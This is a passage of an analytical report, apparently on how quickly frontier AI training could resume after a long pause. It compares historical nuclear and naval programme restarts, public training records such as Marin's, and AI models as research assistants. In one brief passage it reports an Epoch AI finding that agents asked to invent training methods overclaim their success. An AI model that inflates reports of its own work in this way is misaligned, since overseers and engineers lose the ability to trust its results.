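Heat from plutonium-238 powers spacecraft that travel too far from the sun for solar panels. It is a different material from the plutonium in weapons. The United States stopped making plutonium-238 in 1988, when it shut down the reactors at Savannah River, and then bought supplies from Russia. The Department of Energy began a project to resume production in about 2011, with money from NASA, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory produced the first 50 grams in December 2015.

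Four years is short for the nuclear complex, especially after a gap of 23 years. The engineers could use existing research reactors and shielded laboratories, and they had an old stock of neptunium, the raw material. But the 50 grams was only a sample, and the department wanted 1.5 kilograms a year. The target date for that rate slipped into the mid-2020s while staff scaled up the chemistry and waited for space in the reactors.

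### What separates the fast restarts from the slow ones?

The period of dormancy in this table ends with the decision to restart, so adding the restart time gives the whole gap.

| Programme | Dormant for | What survived | Restart time | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1961 | 2 years 8 months | Design teams, test sites | Under 8 weeks | Few |
| US underground tests, 1961 | 2 years 10 months | Design teams, tunnels | 10 days | Few |
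| US Pacific tests, 1962 | 3 years | Design teams | Over 7 months | Ships, aircraft and base; political hesitation |
| German submarines, 1935 | Over 16 years at home | Design and trials abroad, ordinary shipyards | About 5 months | Few, after secret preparation |
| British battleship guns and armour | About 9 years | A smaller industry | Over 4 years | Lost capacity, new type of turret |
| Plutonium-238 | 23 years | Other reactors, raw material | 4 years to a sample | Chemistry, reactor space |
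| Fogbank | About 10 years | Pilot plant, a few records | 8 years | New plant, safety rules, unknown role of an impurity |
| Plutonium pits, first restart | 7 years | Plutonium building, full records | 11 years | Equipment, certification without tests |
| Plutonium pits, second restart | 6 years | Plutonium building, some staff | 6 years to a first pit; 80 a year not yet reached | Equipment, construction |
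| *Astute* submarine | About 10 years without a new design | Shipyard, reduced workforce | 13 years | Lost designers, new software, larger boat |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons | 12 years | Some scientists and documents | Never restarted | No plant or supplies; no attempt |
| US nuclear tests today | 34 years so far | Laboratories, test site | Estimated 6 to 36 months | Instruments, safety approvals |

In all the fast restarts, people had kept practising. The bomb designers of 1961 and the German submarine designers of 1935 had been doing nearly the same work until shortly before the restart, while the *Astute* designers had not. Pit production does not fit this pattern, since Los Alamos staff handled plutonium throughout and the first restart still took eleven years. Practice also seems to help only with the tasks that people practise, as the German navy discovered with its torpedoes.

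It's hard to separate the effect of practice from that of surviving facilities, because a government that pays for one usually pays for the other. The two American restarts of 1961 and 1962 come closest to separating them. The same laboratories needed ten days where a site was ready and more than seven months where they had to assemble one. The skills for producing plutonium-238 had been unused for more than twice as long as those for Fogbank, but production resumed in half the time because the reactors already existed. *Astute* shows that surviving facilities aren't enough by themselves.

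Restart times depended less on good records than one might expect. Pit production had the best documentation of any programme in the table but one of the slowest restarts, while poor records delayed Fogbank by perhaps a year or two. Records couldn't replace a missing glovebox or satisfy a new safety rule. The boxes of pit records in Denver may still have saved a great deal of time, since nobody knows how long the restart would have taken without them.

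New requirements played a part in every slow restart. Y-12 had to make Fogbank in a building that could survive an earthquake. Los Alamos had to certify its pits without a nuclear test. The British navy wanted a type of turret it had never used, and *Astute* became a bigger boat. NNSA's own estimates of how long it would take to prepare a nuclear test vary about fourfold, depending on how many of the rules and measurements apply. A state that broke out of a training pause could ignore most safety rules, so it would probably take less time than the slow civilian and stewardship programmes did. It would still have to meet performance requirements if it wanted a model better than any from before the pause.

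Urgency may matter as much as any of these. Khrushchev, Kennedy and Hitler wanted results immediately and could command whatever resources they needed. The United States could buy plutonium-238 from Russia and had thousands of old pits, so restarting production of either late did little harm. The emergency year of work on Fogbank is therefore more informative than the full eight years, because it shows that a rich organisation in a hurry, with a working plant, could still need about a year to find one thing it didn't know. A similar search might go faster on an AI cluster, because engineers can repeat a short stretch of training within hours, whereas a chemical plant has to make and test another batch.

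### Famous failures

The table is not a representative sample of restarts. Fogbank, *Astute* and the pits attracted auditors, journalists and scholars because they went wrong and cost a lot. Restarts that go smoothly get less attention; the binary alloy restart, for example, received only a short press release. The typical restart is probably faster than the table suggests, though including more abandoned programmes like Iraq's would make restarts look slower.

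Some people also have a motive to blame lost knowledge. In the 2000s, supporters of a new warhead design argued that the country could no longer rely on old materials and departing experts, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* says they used Fogbank as an example. Nuclear Watch, which opposes new warheads, draws the opposite lesson, that the laboratories solved the problem once they gave it some attention. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly argues that GAO found bad management and not a lack of expertise. This understates the loss of knowledge, because GAO explicitly said that NNSA no longer knew how to make Fogbank, but bad management probably accounts for more of the delay.

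An ordinary delay can be mistaken for lost knowledge. In *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, Lewis (2009) complained that a *Los Angeles Times* article had used a minor delay to the warhead's arming and fuzing system to revive the Fogbank story, a year after Y-12 had solved that problem. The two parts were easy to confuse because both were classified and belonged to the same warhead, and forgetting how to build a bomb makes a better story than a late delivery. The loss of a factory is also easy to mistake for the loss of knowledge, because the experts usually leave when it closes and outsiders see only that the product doesn't arrive.

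## How much of the know-how is already written down?

Unlike weapons laboratories, which keep most of their records secret, AI developers have published many of theirs, and copies are stored on computers around the world. What a capable team could do with this public material alone sets a minimum for p, the share of know-how that survives a long pause. Companies' private records would add to that.

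### Training logs

OpenAI kept most details of GPT-3 to itself, but in 2022 two groups published day-by-day records of training models of that size. Meta published its logbook for OPT-175B, which it trained on 992 chips. In about two months, engineers restarted the job by hand at least 35 times after hardware failures and replaced more than 100 machines. The other record covers BLOOM, a model from an open workshop launched by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), dozens of people worked for a year on BLOOM's software, tokenizer and data. A newcomer can learn from these logs what went wrong and what the engineers tried, but chips, model designs and model sizes have all changed since.

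The log for Marin 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from 2025, is more useful here. Marin is an open project with roots at Stanford University, and that summer it was down to one full-time research engineer, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Marin's retrospective describes far more jumps in the loss than in the run for the project's earlier 8-billion-parameter model. Outsiders watching the run online disagreed about the jumps, with some thinking the run was doomed and others that it looked acceptable.

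The team limited the size of each correction to the model and then, on a tip from another researcher, skipped the most extreme corrections. After 80,000 steps, the team could no longer avoid jumps in the loss. They rebuilt the internal state of the optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into corrections) and restarted, but the problem returned within a few thousand steps. A different optimiser also failed. The team then added QK-Norm, which rescales the numbers a model uses to calculate how relevant one token is to another. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the jumps disappeared.

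Marin's team had explicit knowledge of QK-Norm but misjudged whether they needed it. Other developers had already reported that it made large models more stable, and the team considered it before the run. They left it out because their smaller model and a trial of a larger one had been stable without it, which they later blamed on "some hubris". The log now makes that mistake easier to avoid, and Marin's next large model included a version of QK-Norm from the start. But the log doesn't fully explain the failure. Meta seems to have trained much larger models without QK-Norm, so better settings might also have worked, but Marin's team doesn't know which settings those would be.

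### Fully open projects

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its developer may have kept the training data and code private. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) calls a model open source only if the developer releases its training data and code as well as its weights. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test: outsiders must be able to derive the weights again from public sources by following public steps. The four researchers met this test with small models that rank search results, which they trained from scratch, mostly on a handful of chips.

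Larger open-source models perform well but are not the best. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter model came within a few points of strong open-weight models in mathematics and coding. Some releases include checkpoints saved during training, as *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describe. Even a team with no records of its own could use these checkpoints to repeat short stretches of training and check that old software still works on an unfamiliar cluster.

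On 5 November 2026, Marin finished pre-training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active on each token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls this run the largest open and live training run in history. Marin had grown from one full-time employee to ten in a year, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). It publicly documented the model's architecture, data and predicted loss.

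Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, explains the reasons for the design and links to the formula behind the learning rate:

learning rate ≈ 0.0876 × T^(−0.346) × H^(−0.345) × √B

Here T is the total number of training tokens, H is the model's width and B is the number of tokens in each step. With 18 trillion tokens, a width of 6,144 and 46.1 million tokens a step, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.00076. The team used a rate 13/3 times as high for the parts of the model trained with a different optimiser. Anyone can now work out a sensible starting value in a minute, but the formula comes from experiments on smaller models and may not hold at a hundred times the scale.

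Dial worried most about problems nobody had thought of. In the month before launch, he used the new chips as much as possible and looked through many plots by hand. One fault appeared in about one run in ten, at one step in 10,000, when a calculation split across chips went wrong and corrupted the model's output layer. A design choice also looked fine until he raised a learning rate by 20%. Someone who has read about these two problems can avoid them, but would still need practice at noticing new ones.

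Marin's team also relied heavily on its own experience. Its two previous large runs had each ended within 1% of the predicted loss, without any jumps. Dial stayed close to their design because that evidence would not have applied to a very different one. A team without such runs could copy the design but would have less reason to trust its own software and hardware.

### Handbooks and company reports

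Hugging Face's handbook explains decisions that research papers usually leave out, such as the company's decision to restart one of its own training runs after a trillion tokens. Hugging Face says that published reports show what worked and omit the late-night debugging. It also estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now pre-train a model like Llama 3. But the handbook also calls training a "learning-by-doing" discipline, in which a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that does so every year. The estimate of two or three people, like Alex Paino's guess about GPT-4, probably assumes a practised team.

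Hugging Face has a separate handbook, nearly 100 pages long, on splitting a model across chips. The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"* says it draws on more than 4,000 experiments, on up to 512 chips. The software is public too. Megatron-LM, a training framework that several leading open-weight developers use, has about 93,000 lines of core code, and Hugging Face rates it as hard for beginners.

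Companies that release open-weight models usually publish technical reports, and these have been detailed enough for competitors to build on. The Chinese company Moonshot AI based Kimi K2's architecture on DeepSeek-V3's. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model that shares several of Marin's main design choices, including a recent optimiser called Muon. The model finished training without a jump in the loss. When separate groups settle on much the same design and publish it, the design is unlikely to be lost during a pause.

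The reports contain much less information about data and code. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 models or groups of models against 24 criteria for pre-training. The 14 open-source entries met 16 of the criteria on average, and the 27 open-weight entries met about five. None of the 27 came with training code or enough information to reproduce the data. This is partly true by definition, since the paper used the availability of code and data to classify entries as open-source or open-weight.

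Disclosure has also tended to shrink. Across 24 pairs of consecutive releases in the same model family, the score fell in 11 and rose in six. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 for its early models to 5 for V3, 4 for V3.2 and 3 for V4-Flash in 2026. A report with a low score can still be useful, because most of the criteria concern data and computing resources, and the report may explain the architecture very well. But if the trend continues, the public record will fall further behind what the companies do.

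Post-training has the largest gaps. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are collections of automatically graded tasks on which a model practises. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that very little high-quality data of this kind is public and that the open software is immature. Other new companies buy private datasets and hire large engineering teams, but Marin built its own system from public parts and made more than 100 versions of an earlier model, Snowball. Feuer puts the version Marin released nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

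The table shows how much of each ingredient of a frontier run was public in late 2026.

| Ingredient | Status | What outsiders can get | What they can't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Public | Complete designs and code for many open models | Designs of the leading closed models |
| Optimiser | Public | Muon and its variants, with settings | Settings tested at frontier scale |
| Data mixture | Partly public | Trillions of tokens, with code for filtering and mixing | The leading companies' own data and proportions |
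| Reinforcement learning environments | Mostly secret | Small collections, immature software | Environments that companies build or buy |
| Cluster software | Partly public | Frameworks such as Megatron-LM | Companies' own changes for the largest clusters |
| Failure handling | Partly public | Papers from Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI; logs of smaller runs | Full logs and diagnostic tools from the largest runs |

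*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin chose its data mixture, information that would have been close to secret a few years ago. Marin combined 152 open datasets, removed duplicates and test answers, and sorted the rest by topic and quality. The team then trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which proportions would score best. The list of sources, the code and the results of the small runs are public.

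Some of these records are fragile. Feuer says everything needed to reproduce Snowball is on the code-sharing site GitHub and the chat service Discord. If either closed or deleted old material during a twenty-year pause, the explanations could be lost even if the weights and main papers survived, unless someone had archived them.

### How large are the documented runs?

By the standard approximation, pre-training Marin's largest model took:

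6 × (23 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 200 times as much as Marin's model took. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so a factor of 200 is a little over three years of growth. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, took about as much computation as Marin's model, though Marin's benefits from four more years of research. The largest runs of late 2026 are probably bigger than Grok 4's, but their developers haven't published the figures.

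Meta's report on Llama 3 covers training closer to frontier scale. The largest model took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a thirteenth of Grok 4's total. The report documents failures on a cluster of 16,384 chips but doesn't include the training data. Marin used only 768 chips. Meta's 100,000-chip job stopped about once every 18 minutes, and at the same failure rate per chip, Marin's cluster would stop about once every 39 hours. A team could therefore follow Marin's log exactly and still learn little about keeping a frontier cluster running.

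Even so, Marin's run was two and a half times the limit in the MIRI draft. The seized data centre with 10,000 H100s could repeat Marin's pre-training in about a week using 16-bit arithmetic, or in about three days at the low-precision speed assumed earlier. A state that wanted only to exceed the limit could therefore find most of a recipe online. But it would have little reason to break an agreement for a model it could download, and the more capable the model it wanted, the less of the recipe it would find published.

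### AlphaFold 2 and o1

Competitors have sometimes filled in missing parts of a recipe quickly. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won an international contest in late 2020 by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team knew only the general outline of the architecture. DeepMind published the details and the training methods on the day the team announced its own system, RoseTTAFold. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, and AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

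The second case is o1, the first reasoning model, which OpenAI announced in September 2024 without explaining how it was trained. Several companies had their own reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about a tenth as much computation as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the others were further behind than these dates suggest.

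In both cases, just knowing that something worked was valuable, as MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded it would be for a country rebuilding a bomb. Engineers restarting after a pause would know that everything up to the last frontier model had worked, and they would probably have far better records than RoseTTAFold's designers had. This is good evidence that a missing document or company secret would not delay them for years.

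### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

The sociologist Harry Collins found nearly the opposite in the early 1970s, when he studied how physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Its builders had to keep the electric current from turning into a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000 and fitted easily into an ordinary laboratory. For *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), he interviewed physicists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at five in North America.

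Nobody Harry Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. In a later interview, Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, he went further, saying that nobody could make the laser work without having spent time in such a laboratory. People who had all the details but had never built a laser couldn't teach others to build one. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone like that, and both failed.

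Physicists withheld some of the missing knowledge because they were competing with each other, and one admitted that he told the truth but not the whole truth. In other cases the builders didn't know what mattered. One laboratory's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant. Another laboratory was told to shape its electrodes to a precise mathematical curve and found the job impossible, but a British group made adequate electrodes with a file, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins (2001) later counted both the withheld and the unrecognised knowledge as tacit.

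Collins said he had picked an unusually suitable case, a new field in which the important skills were easy to see. He also mentioned a British and a French laboratory that were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. Strong groups already working on a problem could apparently solve it largely by themselves, much as RoseTTAFold's designers did.

A fully open AI project also gives outsiders much more than a physics journal could. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't find out why it failed, and gave up. A team that copies Marin's code has exactly the same program and can compare its loss with Marin's at every training step. Using such a release is more like visiting the lab than reading its article, while an open-weight company's report, without the code or data, is more like the articles of 1970.

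### Why fast copying says little about a team that stopped

The teams that copied AlphaFold 2 and o1 were already doing closely related work. RoseTTAFold came from a University of Washington group that had worked on protein structures for more than two decades and had finished second to AlphaFold 2 in a protein-structure prediction contest. DeepSeek made R1 by further training its new DeepSeek-V3 model. Each team had to add something new to a system it already understood and used every day. After a long pause, a team would have to get the whole system working again before it could add anything.

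RoseTTAFold's designers also needed only 64 chips for four weeks, so the project didn't test the skills needed on a cluster of 100,000. Even though the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu could study what the leaders had done, they used much more computation on experiments than on their final training runs, according to Epoch AI. A dormant team would presumably need at least as much trial and error.

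Active companies can learn from each other without writing anything down. Epoch AI lists gossip between researchers and moves between employers among the ways ideas spread. One of the fixes Marin's team tried came from a personal tip. During a long pause, nobody would be training frontier models, so there would be no equivalent of the laboratory with the working laser. Veterans could fill that role while they remained available. According to Collins, someone who had built the simplest TEA laser before could build another in a few days.

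The most informative test would be to take good engineers who have never done a large training run, give them a large cluster and the public record, forbid them to consult anyone who has done one, and time them. Nobody seems to have tried this. The closest case is Marin, where about ten people went from a difficult 32-billion-parameter run to a much larger and smoother one in little more than a year, mostly with public methods. But they trained several models in between and could ask other developers for advice throughout.

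## Could existing AI models supply the missing expertise?

A team that resumed frontier training after a long pause might have no veterans to ask, but it could ask an AI model from before the pause. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, and storing one is easy. At two bytes per parameter, Marin's 535-billion-parameter model takes up about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. It would fit in the memory of 14 H100s, and the draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

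The simplest job for an existing model is to serve as a searchable record of published work. A harder one is to advise engineers when no document contains the answer. A model could also write and debug training code, or monitor training runs and respond to failures. There is good evidence that models can write and debug code but much less about the other jobs, and nearly all the tests were small.

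### Recalling what people have published

CORE-Bench is a benchmark that tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results when given the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, AI systems did this about 20% of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. The benchmark measures how well a system uses a record it is given, rather than what it remembers, but a team restarting after a pause could give it the public record. CORE-Bench can only include studies that are cheap to rerun, which rules out frontier training.

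OpenAI has released data on something closer to memory. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that companies compare their models by log-perplexity, another name for the loss in pre-training. OpenAI measured it on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. A simple formula converts it into perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between:

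perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these are perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. So the later model could predict a good deal of private code it had never seen, presumably because the code resembles public code. Some of what it couldn't predict would be OpenAI's own methods, and some would be arbitrary, such as the names of variables. The figures can't separate the two.

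The value of a stored model depends heavily on when the pause begins. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the newer rate, delaying a pause by one year would lower the best stored model's loss by about as much as seven years of progress at the earlier rate.

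That comparison is rough. OpenAI's test set is small, and the sudden bend may be an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has this second concern, though the blog's author doubts it. The blog also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training, which log-perplexity leaves out.

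### Giving advice

Anthropic tested its Claude models as advisers, using records of its researchers' work from January to March 2026. In these records, the researchers were using Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Staff picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher did. Suggestions from the best model of November 2025 were rated better 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview, the best model of April 2026, were rated better 64% of the time.

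Choosing moments when the human went wrong favours the models. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's move had been a strong one, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. Suppose an engineer always followed the model's suggestion, and it beat her own idea 64% of the time when her idea was poor and 20% when it was good. She would come out ahead more often than not only if more than about 68% of her ideas were poor. That might be true of a novice on her first large run, but not of a veteran. Both figures also rely on one copy of Claude judging another's suggestions.

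Models did worse on METR's tests of judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included some open-ended tasks alongside the usual programming problems. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. Diagnosing a training run is probably easier for a model to learn than designing an evaluation, because the loss eventually shows whether the diagnosis was right.

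A state that wanted a model better than any built before the pause might also need new ideas. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on the open problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

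Epoch AI's researchers got a much less impressive result when they asked agents to invent a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) compared the agents' attempts with a published technique, unknown to the models, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the technique's gain, after using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The standard was higher than in Anthropic's experiment, because the agents were measured against a finished paper rather than a week's work by two people. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", and a team that has lost the experts who could check such claims might believe them.

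### Writing and debugging training code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

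Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how slow the original code was, so a factor of 52 would be unrealistic on a frontier cluster. When Meta trained Llama 3, its chips already ran at about 40% of their theoretical peak, so rewriting the code could have made the same arithmetic at most 2.5 times as fast.

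An outside test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a target loss as fast as possible. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 autonomous attempts by 18 AI models on a version of the contest focused on optimisers. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, closing 82% of the gap between the starting code and the human record. It had closed about 41% after one day and needed nearly nine days for the rest of its gain. The runner-up closed 54%.

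The models may have seen some of the winning ideas in their training data. That would be a flaw in a test of invention, but a team restarting after a pause would need a model to remember what other people had worked out. An AI agent working on the main contest also found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a fault that human contestants had missed for months. This is the same sort of fault as the torch.sum bug that OpenAI's experts ranked last.

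The scale is tiny, however. In the main contest, entrants train a model with 124 million parameters on eight H100s, and by March 2026 the record time was under 90 seconds. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, a run of that length uses about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly a billionth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

### How much faster do experts work?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which trains frontier models, ending in October 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and its guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimated rate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the method, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it falls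 to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models.

If the pace of progress doubled, researchers' work must have sped up by more than that, because progress also depends on other things. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that better algorithms must have been arriving two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing grew no faster than before, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally estimated a twelvefold speedup.

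Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic would have bought more computing for experiments once its researchers could make use of it. He uses this formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (experiment computing)^0.45

Under it, making progress 2.5 times as fast requires labour to speed up about 5.3 times if computing stays on trend, but only about 3 times if computing also doubles relative to trend. Tadepalli concludes that AI explains less than half of the acceleration. Either way, people who train frontier models seem to work several times faster with AI.

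A restarting team couldn't count on the same gain. The engineers who achieved it were some of the most experienced in the world and could tell which of the model's suggestions were worth trying. A novice might produce code just as fast but for the wrong problem. Faster coding also doesn't shorten the wait for a large run to show whether a choice was right.

### Operating a run

The best public evidence that a model could do an operator's work is a single incident that Anthropic describes. A routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found that an obscure debugging option caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would have expected it to take two to three days. Meta's staff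 needed several hours to several days to investigate a numerical fault, so help of this kind could be valuable.

Anthropic chose the example, though, and doesn't say how often Claude failed at similar problems. With tens of thousands of separate jobs, testing settings one by one causes little disruption. If one job occupied 100,000 chips and each test needed a ten-minute restart, fifty tests would stop the whole cluster for more than eight hours, so an experienced operator would try to think of a less disruptive test.

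Ordinary software already handles most failures in a training run, so an AI operator would mainly have to handle the unusual ones. Nobody seems to have published a test of an AI agent managing a run on even 10,000 chips. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

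| Job | Test | Scale | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Rerun published research | One paper's code and data at a time | Close to the maximum score |
| Adviser | Choose the next step in an investigation | 129 poor and 127 strong human choices | Better than 64% of the poor choices; models beat about 20% of the strong ones |
| Adviser | Invent a training method | Thousands of dollars of chip time | 15% of the human method's gain |
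| Coder | Speed up training code | One small model | 52 times as fast |
| Coder | Improve the NanoGPT optimiser | About 124 million parameters | 82% of the gap to the human record |
| Operator | Find the cause of crashing jobs | One incident, tens of thousands of jobs | Two hours instead of two to three days |

### Private methods and frozen knowledge

A model can supply a company's private methods only if the company trained it on them or gives it the files. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Those developers have strong models of their own, so Anthropic evidently thinks they couldn't get the same information just by asking those models.

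Even a model trained on all of its developer's files couldn't have learned from the record of its own pre-training, because that record didn't exist when the run began. The last frontier model before a pause would therefore contain the least information about its own training run, the one a restarting team would most want to copy. Its developer could fix this by training it further on the record, or just by storing the record with the weights.

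Stored models also don't learn about new chips or software. A model can read a new manual, so this matters less than it would for a printed handbook. But a manual covers only what its writers know, and many faults on large clusters come from unexpected interactions between new parts. The loss of experience that Meta suffered when its hardware changed would also affect a stored model.

Some methods may also work only at large scale. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) raises the possibility that much progress in algorithms depends on training ever larger models. If so, agents that practised on small runs during a pause could become very good at methods that stop helping on large ones, and nobody would find out until large runs resumed.

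### Losing skill by relying on models

As engineers give more of their work to models, they may become less able to work without them. One Anthropic employee, quoted in June 2026, hadn't written any code for about five months. Another said of days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A third missed the small favours that colleagues used to do for each other, such as getting a script to run, now that people ask Claude instead. Such favours are one way a team learns who understands what. These are anecdotes, but a company that sells AI has little reason to exaggerate this problem.

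Junior staff may be affected more than their seniors. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents an economic model of how people pass on tacit knowledge, in which everyone works first as a novice and then as an expert. Novices do routine work for low pay, and in return they get to watch experts and copy the best of what they see. When machines take over the routine work, novices meet fewer experts and learn less. Employers automate too much of this work because they get the savings but don't bear the full cost to later generations.

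Ide derives a formula for how much the economy's long-run growth falls, in percentage points a year:

Δg = 100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here g is the growth rate before automation, a is the share of entry-level tasks that machines take over, x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, θ describes how much experts differ in skill, and T is the length of each career stage. Ide sets g at 2%, x at 65%, θ at 0.5 and T at 20 years. Automating 5% of entry-level tasks lowers annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% lowers it by about 0.35. In the second case, an initial productivity gain of 7% disappears within 20 years.

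These numbers illustrate a mechanism and aren't a forecast. Ide leaves out any help AI gives to innovation and assumes companies use it only to replace novices. The formula also describes a whole economy, so we can't use it to estimate how many months a training team would lose. But AI companies have probably automated far more than 30% of their entry-level coding, and Ide cites a study in which employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers.

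In one variation, junior jobs disappear for twenty years and then return. Growth recovers, but the stock of tacit knowledge is permanently smaller. A twenty-year pause in which existing models did the routine work could have the same effect on AI engineers' tacit knowledge, in addition to what they would lose by having no frontier runs to practise on.

Ide also looks at AI assistants that experts can consult. These assistants partly make up for skills that people failed to learn as novices, but they also give novices less reason to learn. While the assistants are available, their users' ability to work alone may go untested. If an agreement took the models away, as some people propose for the strongest ones, the loss would be larger than if the engineers had never relied on them.

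That loss would grow with time. People still wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code in early 2025, so most senior engineers in late 2026 learned their trade without much help from AI. They could presumably go back to working that way, but engineers who joined during the pause couldn't. Still, a government would have trouble taking away every useful model, because people around the world have already downloaded the open ones. A violator would more likely be left with a weaker assistant than with none.

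### Keeping models, documents or both

A restarting team with internal documents but no strong models would be in roughly the position of the plutonium workers at Los Alamos. It would have the settings, code and logs of successful runs, but would have to find the relevant pages and understand them. Engineers who had spent years delegating to models might do this worse than today's engineers would with the same files.

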